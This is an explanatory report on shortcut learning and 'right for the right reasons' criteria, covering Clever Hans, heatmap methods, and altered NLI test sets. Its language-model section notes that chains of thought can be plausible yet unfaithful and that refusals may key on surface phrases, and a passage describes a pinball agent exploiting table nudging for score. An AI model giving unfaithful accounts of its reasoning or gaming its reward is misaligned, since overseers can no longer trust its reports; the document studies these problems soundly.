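# Right-for-the-right-reasons criteria: from explainable machine learning to the safety of language models

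## What it means to be right for the right reasons

A machine-learning model can give correct answers for bad reasons. Researchers call a model "right for the right reasons" when its answers are correct and based on evidence relevant to the task. They first studied this problem in models that classify images, texts and patient records. It has since come up with language models, whose developers want to know whether a model behaves safely and why.

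### Clever Hans

The usual illustration is Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, calculate and know the calendar, and tapped out his answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the controlled tests that followed.

Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped out the number on a card in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner had seen it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present had. The results were similar for sums. When von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total, Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men knew the total, he got 29 of 31.

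So Hans needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to test whether he had to see it. Hans answered 89% of 56 problems correctly when the questioner was in view, but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was out of view. An earlier round with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten had counted such cases as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse seemed not to need to see anyone.

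After posing a problem, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the count reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they jerked their heads. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but held still until Hans had tapped 14 times, and Hans stopped at 14. About 25 more tests of this kind gave similar results.

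Hans was nearly always right when his questioner knew the answer. People normally checked him with questions they could answer themselves, so ordinary checking could not have exposed the trick.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained machine learning models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

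*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained where the rule came from. Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than the average patient in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of that treatment. A hospital that acted on its predictions would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the asthma rule too. They could have repaired that rule, but they worried that the networks might contain similar rules they would not find, because they could not read the networks. They chose a simpler and less accurate model whose weights they could inspect and correct.

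Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think that later retellings misidentify the fault. The model estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, and for that purpose asthma was a good sign. Its users wanted to know the patient's chance of surviving at home. This seems right, and it matters beyond this example because whether a reason is wrong depends on what people want to use the answer for.

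A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, often by estimating a probability. In the pneumonia study, the categories were death and survival. A feature is one item of information about the input, such as a patient's age, heart rate or chest X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. They fitted their models to the records of 9,847 patients, the training data, and measured accuracy on the other 4,352, the test data. Holding back test data is a good way to catch a model that has only memorized its training cases. It doesn't reveal the problem with the asthma rule, because the test patients came from the same collection of records and asthma went with survival among them too.

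A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of birds. Most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds can score well using the background alone, but then misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. If the user had wanted to sort the birds by habitat, the water would have been the proper evidence. Models pick up shortcuts because training supplies pictures and labels but no information about how to get from one to the other, and the shortcut is often simpler or less noisy than the intended feature.

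A model shows Clever Hans behavior when it gives correct outputs by relying on a shortcut. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found this behavior in a classifier that recognized many photographs of horses by a source tag in the corner. They noticed the tag using attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. These scores can be drawn over an image as a heatmap. A rationale is the part of an input, or the written reason, that someone offers in support of a label or decision. For example, a reader who labels a film review "negative" might underline the words "I left after an hour" as the rationale.

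### Generalization and expert knowledge

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem." The paper goes on to train models by penalizing reliance on irrelevant evidence. Its opening example is the pneumonia model, although it says the model predicted readmission to hospital, whereas Caruana and colleagues say it predicted death. Any physician could have objected to the asthma rule, but evaluating the model on test data would not have revealed the problem, which is a fair argument for bringing experts into the definition.

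However, a model can generalize well without conforming to expert knowledge. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier trained to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, using images from 84,743 participants in a British health study. It was right for 86.5% of the study's held-out images. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, which used a different camera and saw far more disease, accuracy fell to 78.6%, but it was 85.4% among patients whose fovea, the center of the retina, was healthy. The classifier generalized reasonably well, yet eye specialists know of no distinct feature that would let them tell sex from these photographs. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the evidence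 is that they cannot do better than chance.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls a model an "Actually Smart Hans" if it succeeds through features that generalize well but that people do not recognize. There is no expert knowledge for such a model to conform to or contradict, so nobody can certify it under the definition of Ross and colleagues. Some caution seems warranted, because as long as nobody knows what the retinal classifier responds to, nobody can exclude a shortcut present in both sets of photographs. Korot and colleagues also could not rule out that some patients appear in both sets.

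Lasko and colleagues note that hospitals may record the same laboratory test under different codes or in different units. Even a model that relies on exactly the test a physician would consult can therefore fail at another hospital.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Comparing a model's reasons with an expert's requires knowing the model's reasons, and usually only an explanation of them is available. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in practice often means how well it agrees with the reasons they would give themselves. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what determined the model's output.

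Their example of a method whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful is a text generator attached to a classifier. Developers train the generator on human-written explanations, so it learns to write what a person would. For the pneumonia model, it might attribute a low risk score to the patient's youth and normal breathing when the score came from her asthma. By contrast, the heatmap that picked out the source tag was faithful but implausible, and it was useful because it looked absurd. No person would accept the tag as a reason for seeing a horse, but the classifier's decision weakened sharply when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of the pictures.

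Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them does not measure it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the system worked. Faithfulness matters in court, where a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending may be worse off than one who gets no explanation.

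### Five criteria

By this report's grouping, researchers have used at least five kinds of evidence to decide whether a model is right for the right reasons.

1. The model's reasons agree with human reasons. Annotators mark the evidence they would rely on, and researchers measure how far the model's explanation overlaps with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this overlap as a common measure of plausibility, and by itself it is no more than that.
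2. The explanation is faithful. If it is not, its agreement with human reasons tells us about the explanation and nothing about the model.
3. The model responds correctly to intervention. An intervention test changes one suspected cause and measures whether the output changes. Pfungst's blinders were a test of this kind, and so was his deliberate jerk of the head. The smaller blinders show how it can go wrong: an intervention that removes only part of a cue can make the cue look unimportant.
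4. The model succeeds where the shortcut fails. Researchers test it out of distribution, on data unlike the training data in some respect that matters. Ross and colleagues put a gray patch in a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. During training the shade of the patch gave away the digit, and in the test it was random. Their network got 99.6% of the training images right and 55% of the test images. Without the patches, it had scored 96% on the test.
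5. A gain disappears under a meaningless-reason control. This one applies to training methods. Suppose a model improves after developers train it on human reasons. They then repeat the training with random or irrelevant reasons, and if the model improves just as much, the content of the reasons was not what helped.

A model can meet only some of these. The retinal classifier does fairly well on new data, but nobody can compare its reasons with a specialist's, because specialists have none. The asthma rule would stay accurate in any new hospital that also sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and would fail only when somebody used it to decide whom to send home.

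### Two refusals

A language model is a neural network that developers first train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. At that stage it will continue almost any text, including a request for dangerous instructions. The developers then train it further, typically by giving it examples of good replies and by having people or other models score the replies it writes, adjusting the network so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Safe behavior means helping with harmless requests and usually refusing harmful ones. For a model that works as an agent, running programs or using websites, it also means not taking harmful actions. When the score depends only on the reply, training rewards the right output however the model produces it, as with the bird photographs.

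Many language models also write out some reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. It is in plain words, so it is easier to read than a heatmap, but it too can be plausible without being faithful. Its fluency may make this worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites evidence that users rely too heavily on such explanations even when they are incorrect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a persuasive account can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses systematic intervention, as Pfungst did, instead of subjective judgment.

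Suppose someone asks two models how to poison a coworker's coffee without getting caught, and both refuse. One refuses because a person would be hurt. The other refuses because the request contains "without getting caught", a phrase that appeared in many of the requests it learned to refuse. Their replies may be identical, and so may their chains of thought, since either model can write that poisoning people is wrong. To tell them apart, researchers could remove the phrase but keep the poison, or ask both models how to plan a surprise party without getting caught. But while Pfungst knew what it would mean for the horse Clever Hans to do arithmetic, researchers studying a refusal have to decide what the right reason would be before they can test for it. They also have to guess which of the many phrases in the training data the model might be responding to, as Hans responded to his questioner's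 head jerk.

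## Finding wrong reasons in image classifiers with heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in the horse photographs with an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the classifier's output through its calculations to the pixels.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products together and typically outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each category. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 4 for "horse".

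Layer-wise relevance propagation divides this score of 4 among the pixels. It first divides the score among the neurons that fed the "horse" output, in proportion to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the image. Every step preserves the total, so the pixel scores also sum to 4.

For a single neuron, an input's contribution, z, is its value multiplied by its weight. If a neuron with two inputs has a relevance of R, the first input gets

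R₁ = R × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

and the second input gets the rest. Take a neuron with a relevance of 4. Its first input has a value of 2 and a weight of 3, and its second has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, so the contributions are 6 and 2. The first input gets three quarters of the relevance, which is 3, and the second gets 1. Most neurons feed several others in the next layer, and their relevance is the sum of the shares that come back from all of them.

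If the second weight is negative, say −2, the contributions are 6 and −2. The rule then assigns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second, which counts as evidence against "horse". But when contributions nearly cancel, the assigned values can become very large. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, for example, the rule turns a relevance of 4 into 240 and −236. Researchers therefore use variants of the rule. For contributions of 6 and −2, one variant ignores the negative contribution and assigns 4 and 0. Another, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their image-classifying network, assigns 8 and −4. Each pair of assigned values sums to 4, so we can't tell from the sum which heatmap is right, and this is a good reason to check a heatmap by altering the picture.

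Older methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Relevance propagation instead estimates how much each pixel contributed to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle. Relevance propagation highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the network's predictions most.

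### The source tag

The horse photographs belong to Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures in which classifiers must recognize 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarizes the small patches in the whole picture and in fixed regions of it. The neural network was first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

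The Fisher vector classifier and the network did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. (Over all 20 categories, the network was well ahead, with 72.12% against 59.99%.) But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing this.

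Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag strongly affected the Fisher vector classifier but hardly changed the network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the picture a horse. These tests make the case convincing because their results don't depend on trusting heatmaps.

The tag appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, so it cannot account for the whole score. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. It also recognized boats by the water below them and labeled a shipwreck on land as an airplane.

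Heatmaps can also help show whether a classifier relied on the hurdles, which accuracy figures alone may not reveal. Both classifiers found more of the horses when a hurdle was present, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Hurdles tended to appear in pictures taken from the front in mid-jump, and the network did well on horses in that pose.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that had learned to play a pinball video game with only the score as feedback and outscored people. Its heatmaps never highlighted the flippers, the levers that players use to hit the ball. The network steered the ball only by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It sent the ball through one passage four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it across the table to another passage and scored there repeatedly.

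As with the asthma rule, whether this counts as a wrong reason depends on what people want the player for. The network did what its training rewarded and stayed within the game's rules. But on a real pinball table, a few strong nudges would probably have ended the game.

### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Looking at heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

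1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size (20 by 20 in their main analysis).
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Have a person inspect examples from each group and decide whether the classifier is using proper evidence.

The third step also estimates the number of groups. The researchers turn the links into a matrix called a graph Laplacian, which has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump indicate groups with only a few links between them.

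SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" class. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves instead of their heatmaps did not separate the tagged ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. In photographs of airplanes in flight, this usually added strips of plain blue, and one group of airplane heatmaps highlighted those strips. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

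They tested the suspicion by padding the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the airplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it the least. In pictures without an airplane, adding plain sky-like strips raised the score. The strips mattered more at the top and bottom than at the sides, perhaps because a camera pointed at an airplane usually leaves out the ground and rooftops. The network still relied mainly on the airplane itself, but they warn that a camera system using the network to watch the sky might report many airplanes that are not there.

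### Wolves and snow

A heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested this with LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behavior on similar inputs. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, all of the wolves and none of the huskies were in snow, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light.

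Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with explanations, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

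This is a large change, though the test was fairly easy. Snow is easy to see, nearly half of the students had already thought of it, and both errors pointed to it. All the students were also seeing the pictures for a second time, which may have helped by itself.

### X-rays and foundation models

In medicine, a shortcut is harder to recognize and does more harm. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News reported that the classifiers did well on new images from their training collection but far worse on images meant to represent other hospitals. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes an intervention test in which the researchers swapped the written text between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, and found that performance depended on that text.

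Other medical researchers have tested classifiers by removing the evidence they should rely on. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), covering the lungs in the images did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. The paper also cites a study that detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, traced one such failure to a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on general data and then reuse for many tasks. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. They simulated the early months of the pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce. All of their COVID-19 images came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the X-rays of uninfected patients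 came from an older collection at the US National Institutes of Health.

Averaged over infected and uninfected patients, the classifier's accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every image from the older collection correctly. On the GitHub images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients. The test set contained only 25 of these patients, so the 40% figure is uncertain. But the overall score was clearly misleading, since a hospital would need the classifier to tell infected from uninfected patients within the same source.

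To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used a form of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each image. For two X-rays of infected patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. They did not need to know which collection an image came from or guess in advance that text was the problem.

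They found similar behavior outside medicine. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Words inside a picture often help with this matching, so the training makes a model more likely to rely on text, even in later tasks where the text is irrelevant. A classifier built on CLIP got 85.0% of truck pictures right, but only 80.5% after the researchers added a logo to every picture. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logos back to 85.0%. The logo had almost no effect on two other foundation models, which had not learned from captions. However, when these models compared pictures of fish, they responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish.

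One factory-inspection detector flagged defects by comparing each picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of flawless products. It missed 4% of defects, but this rose to 26% after Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures. The heatmaps suggest that the detector had relied partly on fine-grained noise, which the new method smoothed away. Blurring the pictures beforehand restored nearly all of the lost performance. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it studied relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases.

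These shortcuts came partly from how the developers trained the models, so collecting more pictures might not remove them. A shortcut in a foundation model can also carry over to every classifier built on it.

Recent work on models that combine pictures and language relies more on intervention tests. *Chimera* (2025) removed the pictures and tested whether 15 models could still answer questions about them better than chance. It estimated the size of this shortcut at about 15% in openly available models and found it somewhat weaker in larger ones.

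*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) says that researchers have only recently begun to study shortcuts in robotics. If one object is always in view during training when a robot hears "pick up the cup" and another when it hears "open the drawer", the robot can use the objects as cues and ignore the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests for this by swapping the cues and counting how often the robot attempts the cued task instead of the instructed one.

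### Shortcuts nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, which is harder than finding one that researchers planted. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one category in each set. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to pictures from other categories made the model assign more than 85% of them to the marked category. For their comparison models, the figure was below 10%.

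They tested four gradient-based heatmap methods and scored how similar two heatmaps looked. Unrelated pictures score close to 0, and a score above 0.75 means two pictures are very similar. They asked three questions, and the results for the hand X-rays with the tag were as follows.

| Question | Heatmaps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap show a tag that the model uses? | The model's heatmap and an ideal one that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
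| Does it show a tag that the model does not use? | A normal model's heatmap and the same ideal one | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Would anything look odd in pictures without the tag? | Heatmaps from a model that uses the tag and from a normal model | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The methods therefore worked moderately well on a tag that people already suspected, but they also highlighted the tag when the model didn't use it, so someone who suspected the tag could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on it. The methods did poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew about it, perhaps because a heatmap over a background looks much the same whether or not the background is blurred.

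Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the heatmaps would not have alerted anyone. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4 in that row, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. The heatmaps did change, but a person would not have known what the change meant.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4. With heatmaps it was 3, the midpoint of the scale, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible signals. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures how strongly a classifier responds to a named concept such as "tag".

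These results conflict less with the discovery of the source tag than they seem to. In the last row of the table, the person has only pictures without the tag. Nobody suspected the tag in Pascal VOC, but the dataset contained tagged pictures, and anyone who saw a heatmap highlight an empty-looking corner could tell that something was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test relevance propagation or SpRAy. Their results are a better guide to cases where the shortcut is missing from the available pictures or invisible to people.

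Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained another program to tell from an explanation which sort of classifier had produced it, and tested the program on classifiers it had not been trained on. From heatmaps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did about as well with pictures that lacked the signal and came from unaffected categories, where people could see nothing unusual.

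This is strong evidence that the information is there. It is less useful for finding an unknown shortcut, because Cardozo and colleagues trained the program on examples of the signal it had to detect. Someone building such a program for a hospital's classifier would first have to guess what the shortcut might be.

SpRAy doesn't require such a guess, and later work has extended it. *Finding and removing Clever Hans* measures how many categories in a large dataset are affected by shortcuts, and then reduces the classifiers' reliance on them. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) found shortcuts in four medical datasets and made models rely on them less, including vision transformers, a newer type of network.

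Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with few pictures and a shortcut that held for nearly all of them. They used it to sort pictures by whether the shortcut was present, a step that many methods for correcting a classifier require. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare, although they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labeling the pictures by hand. The difficulty with rare exceptions makes sense because SpRAy relies on differences between heatmaps. The tagged horses stood out because most horse pictures had no tag. If every horse picture had had a tag in the same corner, the heatmaps might have formed a single group, and a person would have had to notice the tag without help from the sorting.

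## Finding wrong reasons in text classifiers with altered test sets

Researchers can find a shortcut without heatmaps if they can guess what it is. They create inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, then check which answer the classifier gives. Examples include a landbird in front of a lake and a request to plan a surprise party without getting caught.

This method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works even on a system whose internals can't be inspected. It suits text well because swapping two words can reverse the right answer while leaving the rest of the text nearly unchanged.

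### HANS

Much of this work uses a task called natural language inference. A classifier reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false (contradiction). In the late 2010s, many researchers treated this task as an important measure of how well a program understood language.

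McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. Such a classifier would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor," but would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge."

They had good reason to suspect this from MultiNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. They found 2,158 pairs in which this word-overlap rule gave the right answer and only 261 in which it gave the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a classifier could classify them correctly by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the word-overlap rule.

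McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS around three heuristics. The lexical overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The subsequence heuristic also requires those words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the constituent heuristic requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The heuristics are right on half of the templates and wrong on the rest.

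They tested four classifiers trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, a Google language model that researchers fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks. It got 84% on MultiNLI's own test and the following scores on HANS.

| Heuristic | Pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
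| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The other three classifiers scored between 1% and 11% on cases where the heuristics gave the wrong answer. A classifier that guessed would get about 50%, so scores near zero mean that these classifiers were consistently giving the heuristics' answers.

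People did not make the same mistakes. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS, so the sentences are fairly hard. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

However, the premise in every HANS pair contains all the words of the hypothesis, so a classifier that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test, from 2018, in which Naik and colleagues reduced the overlap by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which doesn't change the right answer. That test also provided evidence that classifiers relied on overlap.

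BERT didn't always follow the heuristics. It correctly classified 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of pairs in which the hypothesis swapped subject and object. It could probably tell subjects from objects, since other research had found that it did well on grammatical tasks that require the distinction. McCoy and colleagues think it failed because the training data did too little to teach it to use the distinction in this task.

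### Classifiers that see half the problem

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove the evidence that the task requires, as the medical researchers did when they covered the lungs in X-rays. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, another large collection of sentence pairs, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%.

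The cues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Online workers saw a caption as the premise and had to write an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction, and they wrote them in similar ways. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a reason. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or a beach with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example about the dogs in the field had "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailment and a purpose in the neutral sentence.

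*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection creates. The correlation involving the word "nobody" clearly comes from data collection, because nothing about the word makes a sentence false.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, which researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, it got 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for classifiers that saw both sentences. So careless human writing can't be the only source of these cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language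 Inference* (2024) found that language models leave cues too, since hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentence pairs that language models had written.

These results show that a classifier can get a high score on SNLI without doing any inference, so a high score is weak evidence of inference. They don't prove that a classifier which sees both sentences ignores the premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis has to rely on hints in it, but one that is also given the premise might well use it.

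Gururangan and colleagues tried to settle this by splitting the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full classifier they tested classified 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs correctly and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on the cues. The drop is large, but the hypothesis-only classifier got every hard pair wrong by definition, so a full classifier that used only the same cues would have scored near zero on them too. The 72.7% score suggests that the full classifier was also using something else, quite possibly the premise.

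Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They chose SNLI pairs whose answer a simple classifier could get from cues in the hypothesis, then rewrote the premise to change the answer while keeping the hypothesis the same. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, contradicts it. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara. A classifier that used only the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

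RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs right. It therefore used the premise most of the time, even though its training data contained many cues. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on pairs that the rewriting changed from neutral to entailment. The model may still have relied on the cues in those pairs.

They conclude that a successful partial-input classifier should serve as a warning. This seems right to me for SNLI, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) tested more tasks and datasets and found that full classifiers do rely on partial-input cues in some of them.

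A dataset may contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. Some shortcuts, such as word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, involve both sentences, so a classifier given only the hypothesis can't use them.

### Argument comprehension

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, combined partial inputs with an altered test set. In their task, a classifier reads a claim and a reason for it, and has to choose which of two further statements, called warrants, connects them. For example:

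- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: Nobody has to use Google.
- Warrant 1: Rival search engines do not send their users on to Google.
- Warrant 2: Rival search engines all send their users on to Google.

The first warrant is correct, because people have a real choice only if the other search engines are separate. BERT's best run answered 77% of the test questions correctly, 3 points below the average for people without training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, since a classifier needs to know a fair amount about search engines and monopolies to answer a question like this one.

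They found that the word "not" often indicated the correct answer. In 64% of the questions, exactly one of the warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. Other common words helped too. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason brought the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead brought it to 73%. They added these gains of 4 and 2 points to the 71% and concluded that cues account for all of the full classifier's 77%. But these figures are the best runs of separately trained classifiers, so they don't show how the full classifier reached its answers.

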